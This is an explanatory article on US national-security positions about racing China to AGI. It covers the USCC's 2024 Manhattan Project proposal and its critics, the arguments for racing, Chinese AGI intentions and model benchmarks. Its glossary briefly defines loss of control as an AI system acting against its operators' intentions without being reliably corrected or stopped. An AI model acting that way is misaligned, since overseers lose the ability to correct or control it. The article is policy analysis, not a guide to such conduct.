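# United States national security positions on racing to AGI, 2023–2026

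## The national security community and what it means by racing

The US national security community is a loose group of current and former officials, military officers, legislators, commissions and think tanks that work on defense, intelligence and foreign policy. Since 2023 its members have argued over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In this debate, racing means trying to reach AGI before a rival and accepting added risk or cost to do so. Some hold that the United States must build AGI before China does. Others think a race would leave the country less safe even if it won, because haste makes accidents more likely or because a frightened rival might attack first.

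### Who speaks, and with what authority

Law and executive policy carry the most weight because they are binding. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in November 2026 against one way Chinese companies gain access to advanced Nvidia chips, using them remotely through data centers in third countries. Executive orders direct federal agencies. One of President Trump's first acts on returning to office was to sign an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance," according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. A cabinet secretary's speech carries less weight because it describes what an administration intends, and the administration can change its mind.

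The congressional advisory commission that matters most here is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000. Under USCC's *Charter*, congressional leaders appoint its twelve members, who must report every year on the security implications of trade with China and recommend action to Congress or the president. The commission can hold hearings and request information from the Defense Department and the CIA, but it cannot carry out its own recommendations. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations, and the November 2026 edition made 30, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). All twelve commissioners voted for the 2024 report, which is good evidence of bipartisan agreement on the document as a whole but weaker evidence of how strongly each commissioner felt about any one line in it.

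Think-tank reports have no official standing, but readers often mistake them for the position of the institution that published them. RAND, a nonprofit research organization with long ties to the Pentagon, started an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023, according to *On the Geopolitics of AGI* by Mitre and Predd, who lead it. In 2025 the initiative and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five papers they had commissioned from six experts. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race might make the world more stable, while Miles Brundage argues that unbridled competition invites disaster. Attributing either view to RAND would therefore tell readers little. The initiative is funded by RAND's operating income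 and by gifts from philanthropic funders, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who according to RAND have no influence over its findings.

Former officials speak only for themselves, and their proposals do not commit the government to anything. People listen to them because they have run national security institutions and sometimes return to them. In 2023, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison proposed AI arms control. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a federal commission on AI, helped propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

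### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Two documents can both call for reaching AGI first but define AGI differently. The USCC's 2024 report defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains," and adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." Mitre and Predd use a less demanding definition, "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks."

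Suppose a system did most office work as well as a competent professional but could not match the best mathematicians or military planners. It would probably count as AGI under RAND's definition but would fall well short of the USCC's. Two officials could therefore look at the same system and disagree about whether the race was over. The USCC's definition also sets two different standards, since its first half requires only parity with humans and its second half requires superiority over the best of them at everything. The second standard comes close to superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Mitre and Predd call the threshold of AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable," which makes it hard to tell when the race has ended under either definition.

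Since 2026, the Trump administration has added to the confusion by using "super intelligence," or SI, as its name for AI in general. When Washington and Beijing announced new talks in September 2026, the White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. An American official who speaks of SI in late 2026 may therefore mean only the models already on the market.

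Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from nuclear strategy. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or deter the leader. Deterrence means discouraging an action, either by threatening retaliation (punishment) or by making the action unlikely to succeed (denial). A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a preemptive attack responds to a strike the attacker believes is imminent. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. Arms control covers the limits, tacit or explicit, that rivals accept on weapons or dangerous technologies, and verification is checking that the other side keeps to them. Loss of control, a newer term, means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.

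### Four things called the AI race

A race is plainly under way in the sense that companies are competing with one another. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, write that leading American and Chinese firms are racing to achieve AGI. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest about $650 billion in 2026 alone. Brookings adds that some Chinese firms talk about AGI, but Chinese policymakers and most of the industry care more about efficient models and wide adoption. The firms also have a commercial interest in portraying AI as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies began to cite China to ward off regulation, with Mark Zuckerberg telling the Senate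 in 2018 that restrictions on areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind.

A government crash program is a publicly funded, top-priority effort to build a technology quickly, on the model of the Manhattan Project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended one for AGI in 2024. Such a program needs a goal that its managers can recognize when they reach it. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) objects that AI has no endpoint comparable to a working bomb or a moon landing. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, makes a similar objection in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*. He argues that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor.

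The aim can also be to slow a competitor. Developers need advanced chips for the computing power, or compute, that trains and runs AI models, and the United States restricts exports of these chips to China. A government could pursue this policy vigorously without spending anything on AGI of its own. The USCC judged in 2026 that China still has far less computing power than the United States, mainly because of these restrictions, according to UA.News. The commission also found that Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips remotely through data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere, a practice that the new Commerce rule addresses.

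Military adoption, finally, is the use of existing AI by armed forces and intelligence agencies. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, think the US position is much less secure in adoption than in frontier research. Security agencies lack early access to the newest models, procurement is slow, and China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into weapons. If Kahl and Mitre are right, a country that develops AGI first could still deploy it after a rival does.

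A person can support one kind of racing and oppose another. In May 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited the need to win the AI race as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. To Sacks, winning meant that most of the world would run on American technology, so more exports would help. Someone mainly concerned with keeping compute from China could also cite the race as a reason to oppose the sale, given what the USCC later reported about data centers in third countries.

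Kahl and Mitre divide the subject differently, into five races with China: to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should try to avoid. They treat chip controls as a way to protect the American lead in innovation. Kreps and colleagues did not impose a definition of racing on the contributors to their volume, and they observe that several contributors describe a competition for an unspecified AGI-enabled weapon. It is hard to judge how much risk the pursuit of such a weapon justifies without knowing what the weapon is.

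### Two starting points before 2023

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made an early case for caution in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He accepted the military's reasons for seeking technological superiority but denied that superiority is the same as security. He argued that complex, opaque and novel technologies that interact with one another will produce accidents, unexpected effects and openings for sabotage, as nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks did. Superiority strengthens deterrence, but deterrence is "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents." New technology also spreads quickly to countries with lower safety standards, whose accidents can affect the United States. Danzig therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to raise the risk of losing control, and he saw little help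 in keeping a human "in the loop." As he told Breaking Defense in *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), "Error is as important as malevolence." He wanted the military to plan for failures and design systems that recover from them, and he wanted Washington to work with its opponents on incident reporting, shared controls and treaties. He conceded that nobody could reliably estimate the risks, so his argument rests on historical analogy and gives no indication of how much superiority would be worth giving up. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argued that falling behind was less of a danger to each country than the perception of a race, which would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

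The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) started from the opposite fear. Congress created it through a 2018 defense bill, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its members, according to The Washington Times (2021). Its final report appeared on March 1, 2021. CNAS, which had published Danzig's report less than three years earlier, welcomed it the same day in *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans that their country was unprepared and that "we must win the AI competition" with China, which they called a peer in many areas of AI. They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chipmaking, and they wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *A Strategy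 for Competition and Cooperation* favors "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors over a break with China, warns that severing research and trade ties could be costly for Americans, and proposes a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on emerging technologies. Neither Schmidt and Work's letter nor the summary of Danzig's report mentions AGI. Schmidt and Work had in mind a long competition over economic strength and military use, which others later recast as a race to build AGI.

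### AI in late 2026

The technology has advanced a long way since those reports. In a November joint report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were already widely used across the American economy and performed close to the frontier. The committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and it sees the risks growing as the Chinese models improve. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that Washington and Beijing expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). How close current models are to AGI depends on the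 definition. Brundage forecast in 2025 that AI could do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. If he proves right, AI will arguably meet RAND's definition but not the USCC's.

### Timeline

| Date | Document or event | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| May 30, 2018 | CNAS publishes Danzig's warning about the pursuit of superiority | Former official, think tank |
| March 1, 2021 | NSCAI calls for winning the AI competition with China | Congressional commission |
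| 2023 | Kissinger and Allison propose AI arms control | Former official and scholar |
| November 19, 2024 | USCC recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI | Congressional commission |
| January 2025 | Trump signs an order on American AI dominance | Executive policy |
| 2025 | Schmidt and co-authors propose MAIM | Former commission chair and others |
| July 9, 2025 | Foreign Affairs publishes Kahl and Mitre on five AI races | Former official and think-tank researcher |
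| July 2025 | The Trump administration releases its AI Action Plan | Executive policy |
| September 2025 | RAND publishes the papers by Kreps and colleagues | Think tank |
| September 25, 2026 | The White House announces an AI dialogue and incident channel with China | Executive policy |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department acts against remote access to Nvidia chips | Binding rule |
| November 18, 2026 | The USCC publishes USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers the AI "tech stack" | Congressional commission |
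| November 20, 2026 | House Homeland Security Committee issues the joint report on Chinese AI models | Congressional committees |

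## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published its annual report. The report's first key recommendation was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI.

The commission exists partly to raise ideas before Congress is ready for them. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that legislators spend their days on "the alligators closest to the boat" while the commission looks further ahead. It usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat. For the 2024 report, it heard 59 expert witnesses, took both classified and open briefings, and stopped adding material on October 11, according to USCC. The commissioners then voted to designate ten of their 32 recommendations as particularly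 important.

Press accounts called the AGI program the top recommendation because it is numbered first of the ten, but the commission does not say the list is ranked. *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024) covers export controls, import controls, reviews of outbound investment and coordination with partners, and does not mention AGI. Cleveland left the security recommendations to her vice chair, Reva Price, so the omission is only weak evidence of how much the commission cared about the idea.

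### The recommendation, clause by clause

The proposal is about 130 words long. It doesn't include an agency to run the program, a budget, a deadline, or anything about safety.

The commission's definition of AGI sets two standards, parity with humans and superiority over the best of them. This is a practical defect in a procurement program, because a contract has to specify what the government is buying. Early reports, such as Burgan's for the trade publication MeriTalk, quote the commission as wanting systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds." The text now on the commission's website uses "surpass" instead of "usurp."

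The commission also asks Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others." Multiyear authority lets an agency commit to purchases over several years instead of contracting again with each annual appropriation. Companies have more reason to build data centers if they know the government will keep buying. The money would go to existing companies, not a new government laboratory. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Kuiken confirmed that the program would need contracts with AI companies and said the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch."

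The last clause would have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem." The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its own orders ahead of other customers'. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the week the report came out that the government would get priority for every graphics processor (GPU) Nvidia sells, as well as for capacity in existing data centers, AI models and electrical transformers. It could not seize private property, but Ball thought the result would still come close to "command-and-control powers" over whatever the program needed.

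If a chipmaker had promised its entire spring output to three cloud companies, a DX-rated order for half of that output would be filled first, and the cloud companies would have to share the rest or wait. The rating would change who gets the chips without increasing the supply. It could leave the program's own contractors short, because the companies that would build AGI for the government are also the largest commercial buyers of the same hardware. The amount of disruption would depend on which "items" the secretary rated, and the commission did not define the AI ecosystem.

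### Where the idea came from

Within the commission, the proposal seems to have started with Kuiken, who told Axios what he had said to his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table." According to ChinaTalk, Kuiken had been senior national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, who appointed him to the commission. His background makes it hard to call the recommendation a project of the incoming Trump administration.

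Jacob Helberg became the proposal's most quoted defender. The technology chapter of the annual report draws on USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the record of a February 2024 hearing at which Helberg gave an opening statement. On the day the report was published, he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take this extremely seriously. Kuiken said at the report's release that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first, according to The Washington Times (2024). Evidence about what China is doing now could support or refute Helberg's claim, but Kuiken's is conditional and could be true even if China were not yet pursuing AGI.

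Many readers saw a third influence in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that AGI was near and that the US government would have to take charge of building it. Commenters on a forum thread, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, blamed the essays for the recommendation as soon as it appeared. The timing and the analogy both fit, but the commenters offered no proof that any commissioner had relied on Aschenbrenner, and the commission does not cite him in the recommendation.

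Ball suspected that some commissioners had inserted the passage late to test public reaction. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear nowhere else in the report, which is almost 800 pages long. He also thought the prose didn't match the rest of the report, citing the word "usurp" as an example. Kuiken's account is compatible with this, since he describes the proposal as something one commissioner brought to the others rather than a product of the staff's research.

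### The evidence for urgency

The commission gives no argument in the recommendation itself, so the case for it has to come from the technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). In that chapter, the commission starts from the premise that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor." It then compares the two countries in chips, computing power, models and data, and concludes that the United States leads in most of them.

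The commission cites an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies' AI models trailed by at least a year, and in April Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the gap at two years or more. By June, some analysts thought models from Baidu and Zhipu AI had matched GPT-4 on certain measures, though GPT-4 was more than a year old by then.

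Other figures are more worrying for Washington. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of elite AI researchers working in the United States fell from 65 to 57 percent, while China's share rose from under 3 to 12 percent. By one estimate, China's state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 had already passed $150 billion when the government announced another $47.5 billion fund. Chinese companies under US sanctions were also renting computing power they could not buy. For example, iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that Washington blacklisted in 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips.

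These numbers are reasonable support for tighter export controls and for policies to attract researchers. They are much weaker support for a crash program to build AGI, because they don't show when AGI might arrive or whether the Chinese government is trying to build it. The commission describes Chinese goals that are industrial and military. Premier Li Qiang's "AI+" initiative is meant to spread AI through the ordinary economy. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI directly, and the largest groups were for autonomous vehicles and for intelligence and surveillance. Ball doubted that large general-purpose models would drive such uses. The commission warns that the contract data are old and incomplete.

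The chapter also contains some evidence against state-directed technology programs. The commission quotes researchers who found that most of China's government investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions" because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management. It also cites the head of Baidu, who complained that China has too many large language models and is wasting computing power on them. The commission gives no argument that the US government would choose better than China's. A defender could answer that the American program would avoid the worst of these problems because it would pay companies that already lead the world.

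### Lovely's criticism and the commissioners' reply

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist writing a book on the race to build superintelligence, published the most direct attack on the report's evidence within hours of its release. He counted only a handful of references to AGI in 793 pages, all of them in the recommendations, and concluded that the commission had nothing to support Helberg's claim about China. China's 2017 AI plan does aim for world leadership by 2030, but Lovely noted that its target for the industry was 1 trillion yuan, about $138 billion at the exchange rate the commission uses. That target implies ordinary industrial growth and is far below what a country expecting AGI would presumably forecast.

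Lovely compared the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians justified a military buildup by claiming that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

Lovely also listed technical mistakes that do appear in the commission's text. The commission refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3," which never existed, and to "OpenAI, a closed model," although OpenAI is a company. It also writes that generative models "can transmit algorithms into text." One reader replied to Lovely that a person can grasp how much AGI would matter without knowing much of the technical detail. That is true, but the mistakes suggest that nobody with a working knowledge of AI checked the chapter, which matters when the commission is proposing to reorder the country's supply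 of computing hardware.

The same reader objected that a plan from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. Lovely answered that a commission with this mandate had looked for evidence and reported none, which he considered fairly convincing in itself. But the commission received classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a classified annex, so it may have had evidence that it left out of the public report.

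Kuiken's own explanation, however, makes secret evidence seem unlikely. He told Axios in February 2025 that he had urged his colleagues to assume they could be surprised "at any time" by how advanced China was, rather than wait for the intelligence community to discover that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This argument for acting without evidence had gained some force in January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that many Americans had not expected from China. DeepSeek's success showed that a Chinese company could build a strong model, but not whether Beijing had an AGI program. The possibility of surprise also does not help Congress decide how much to spend, since China could surprise the United States in quantum computing or biotechnology too.

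Axios also asked about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week," and added that there were "definitely risks along the way." His answer concerns which government should have AGI. People who worry about loss of control think that whichever government builds it might be unable to control it, and on that point he promised only future conversations. Asked whether a race called for more regulation, Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, said he would be more concerned if the United States were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead."

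### How well the Manhattan Project fits

Ball's main complaint was that the commission had proposed an enormous project without asking how it would work. Most of his questions concern the Manhattan Project analogy, and several are easier to judge by comparison with that project's history.

The first difference is where the experts worked. During the Second World War the Army brought physicists and engineers from universities and industry into a program under its own command. Kuiken argues that the Manhattan Project, like the Apollo program, consisted of contracts with industry. Companies did build and run the large plants, but the government controlled the plan they followed. In 2024 the people who knew how to build frontier AI worked for rival companies with different technical approaches. Ball asked whether the government would merge these companies, who would then choose among their methods,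 and what would happen to the many employees who are not US citizens. The original project relied heavily on émigré scientists, so a strict citizenship rule would depart from that model as well as exclude talented people.

An AGI program would be much harder to keep secret than the wartime project, which hid whole towns and was still infiltrated by Soviet spies. Its existence would be public from the start, and its contractors would be companies whose business is selling access to their models. The commission reports that Chinese companies had built much of their own AI on models that American companies released openly. A secret program would have to stop its contractors from releasing models this way, and the commission does not discuss whether they would accept this. Publicity also carries a strategic risk. In 2025 Eric Schmidt and his co-authors objected that a crash program of this kind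 would give rivals a reason to sabotage it.

The wartime scientists also knew what they were trying to make. They were unsure how best to produce the nuclear material, so they pursued several methods at once. A crash program can handle that uncertainty by funding every plausible method. It works less well when managers cannot agree on what would count as success, and the commission's definition leaves them unable to agree. Ball added that nobody knew whether AGI would require data centers costing $100 billion or more. OpenAI's o1 model had recently shown gains from using more computing power to answer questions rather than to train the model, and Ball noted that the two uses call for different data centers in different places.

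Finally, the atomic bomb had one customer, the government, which paid for it and owned it. AI companies sell to businesses and consumers around the world, and DX-rated orders would take priority over theirs. Ball asked whether, if the program succeeded, the military would release AGI to the public or keep it for the government and chosen partners. He also noted that the same government was investigating Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia on antitrust grounds and trying to break up Google, which he described as the world's largest owner of computing power.

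Ball doubted that the United States would win a race on these terms. He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who believed that China could build a gigawatt data center in about six months and gather its scattered chips there if its leaders decided to. An authoritarian state may do well in a contest of centralization.

Ball's question about what the government would add has become more pressing since he asked it. The largest American technology companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so public money looks less necessary for building data centers than it did in 2024. It might still buy tighter security or a claim on the finished system.

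### What followed

When the 2024 report came out, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that Congress often does not act on the commission's recommendations. Less than three months later, Axios reported that Congress was largely occupied with reconciliation, the procedure for passing budget bills by simple majority. The commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up.

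By November 2025 the commission had other priorities. The first of its ten key recommendations was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission also asked for another sweeping technology initiative, this time mainly for quantum technology. It repeated the first-mover argument it had made the year before, but now mentioned AI only in parentheses. "Whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy, it wrote, in a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

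The commission has not disowned its earlier view. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper published in March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts. But its argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that a country wins the race by reaching AGI first. Open models take less computing power to deploy, and Chinese factories that adopt them generate industrial data that competitors cannot get. *Two Loops* warns that China could therefore build lasting advantages in AI even if American controls on the chips used for training succeed. On this view, the United States could reach AGI first and still fall behind in manufacturing.

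The report of November 18, 2026 again gave AI high priority, along with chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia. It emphasizes the hardware and software that AI depends on. According to UA.News, the commission found that the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that Huawei and Cambricon, the main Chinese alternatives, still lag behind. China also remains weak in memory chips, manufacturing equipment and the software that makes Nvidia's processors easy to program.

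Eight days before that report, the commission's bulletin highlighted proposed Chinese rules that would restrict exports of frontier AI models, according to the list of publications in USCC's *Research*. The proposal suggests that Beijing now regards its best models as strategic assets. This is closer to Helberg's 2024 claim than anything in the chapter meant to support it, although a government can guard its models without racing to build AGI.

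## The case that the United States must race

When the USCC proposed a race to AGI, it left out most of the reasoning. Legislators, analysts and AI companies have supplied it elsewhere, usually a piece at a time. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. **AGI may come soon.** Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that, if computing power and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, AGI was plausible by 2027. AGI systems could then do AI research themselves and reach superintelligence soon afterward.
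2. **Whoever has it first gains great power.** AI "has the ability to create superpowers," said Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as reported by Quaggin (2026), in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*.
3. **China is trying to build it or will try.** The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research organization, holds that China's party-state already sees general intelligence as both attainable and necessary.
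4. **Beijing would not match American restraint.** The journalist Derek Thompson often hears this claim when he talks to people about AI safety, according to Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*.
5. **An American lead is safer for the world and buys time for safety work.** The AI company Anthropic counts the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) leading in AI among the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. Aschenbrenner added that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage.

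If all five premises are true, an American pause would change who builds AGI first without preventing anyone from building it. The argument can hold even if each premise is somewhat doubtful, because its defenders need only show that falling behind is likely enough, and bad enough, to outweigh the dangers of haste.

Mast was speaking in June 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, alongside Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who called the AI race a "moral race" as well as an economic and security one. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that America's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. But Mast and Banks were there to discuss export controls on chips. It is possible to favor slowing China down without favoring a crash program, and their remarks support the first at least as much as the second.

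### Timing and power

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage expects AGI for computer-based work by the end of 2027, while Sarah Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Defenders of racing can answer that a government must prepare for a plausible early date, much as Michael Kuiken urged his fellow commissioners to assume China could surprise them.

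An early date for AGI is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that racing is the right way to do so. Brundage has one of the shortest forecasts in this debate, and he thinks unbridled competition invites disaster. A late date weakens the case for racing more clearly. If AGI is twenty years off, a lead of a few months in 2026 is weak evidence of who will get there first, and policies on talent and chipmaking probably matter more than a crash program.

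The premise about power strongly affects what people are willing to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. It found that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, one that would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that nuclear security experts have a hard time accepting that superintelligence would let China neutralize American nuclear forces. Hawks can reply that an advantage in cyber operations or weapons design would be worth having even if it left nuclear deterrence intact. On that weaker claim, however, losing the race would be a serious setback but would not end American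 independence, so winning it would justify less risk.

### Whether Beijing wants AGI

The USCC had little evidence in 2024 that China's government was pursuing AGI. There is more evidence now, but it is mixed. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it is "not the North Star" for China's AI community as it is for Silicon Valley, and might never be.

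The best documentary evidence that AGI is becoming a higher priority for China is the country's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026. The plan includes a directive to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence," according to the English text in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. No consequential national policy document had mentioned AGI before, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026).

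This line is easy to overinterpret. "Explore" does not commit anyone to a date or a budget, and the phrase comes at the end of a list that also includes robotics and swarms. The translation is also open to dispute. The Chinese word *tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose," and the plan's next sentence uses it for the general-purpose large models that companies already offer. A 2017 Chinese AI plan used the same phrase that translators now render as AGI, and some readers think it meant only AI with many uses.

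Several specialists think AGI is not the Chinese government's main aim. According to Brookings, Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and that their goal is not AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI resembles electricity, which mattered because so many industries came to use it. Sheehan told Thompson that AI is "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most, but that they judge new developments without assuming that these lead to AGI.

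Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as a goal and that other labs discuss recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) on earnings calls. Chorzempa described himself as an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that by November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training," and has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

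Jamestown treats Wu's words as a sign of what the party-state thinks, which is a large step because executives have their own reasons to promise investors great things. Its argument about how Beijing organizes technology is better. The state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. A government that works this way may not need its own AGI program. Remler (2026) adds in *Red Lines*, another CNAS report, that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party's demands. So if DeepSeek built AGI, Beijing could presumably use it even if it hadn't asked for it.

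China might also be pursuing AGI by a route that Americans are not watching. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese belief that AI may need to learn through robots, drones and vehicles in the physical world, whereas many Western companies expect to reach AGI through large language models. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose essay Thompson quotes, connects this belief to China's deep supply chain for robots and its shortage of advanced chips, the reverse of the United States' position. Chinese researchers who think this way tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, without a sudden intelligence explosion. Their view supports the claim that China is trying to build AGI, but it weakens the claim that the two countries are in a sprint.

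The evidence shows that some leading Chinese companies want AGI and that the state is keeping the option open, but it does not show a Chinese crash program. Hawks can still argue the second half of their premise, that China *will* try. Dean Ball, who had criticized the USCC's proposal, was relieved in December 2025 that Beijing did not seem focused on AGI, but he worried about what would happen if that changed. In an interview that ChinaTalk quotes, he said that the later a country starts, "the higher the cost you have to pay."

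Ball's worry is a reason for Washington to watch China closely, and perhaps a reason not to race, because a visible American crash program might persuade Beijing to start its own. Hawks would answer that China's leaders can already see what American companies are spending, so official restraint would hide very little.

### The size of the American lead

Most recent estimates of the gap are shorter than those the USCC cited in 2024, which put Chinese models at least a year behind. Chinese labs tend to trail by "just months," according to AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, gives one of the lowest figures, two or three months, down from 12–14. Researchers at Chinese labs say they trail by months or more, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). But Zhipu cofounder Tang Jie,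 quoted by Remler, said in early 2026 that the gap might be widening.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. Remler compares models from around the start of 2026. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on fixing complicated software problems, the best Chinese systems scored about 50 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 55. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 56.2 percent, better than GPT-5.2's 54 but well short of Claude's 65. Remler finds a larger and growing gap in cybersecurity. Chinese models could handle simple security tests but needed human guidance for multi-step attacks, while the older GPT-5 could complete some tasks at the level of a midlevel human operator.

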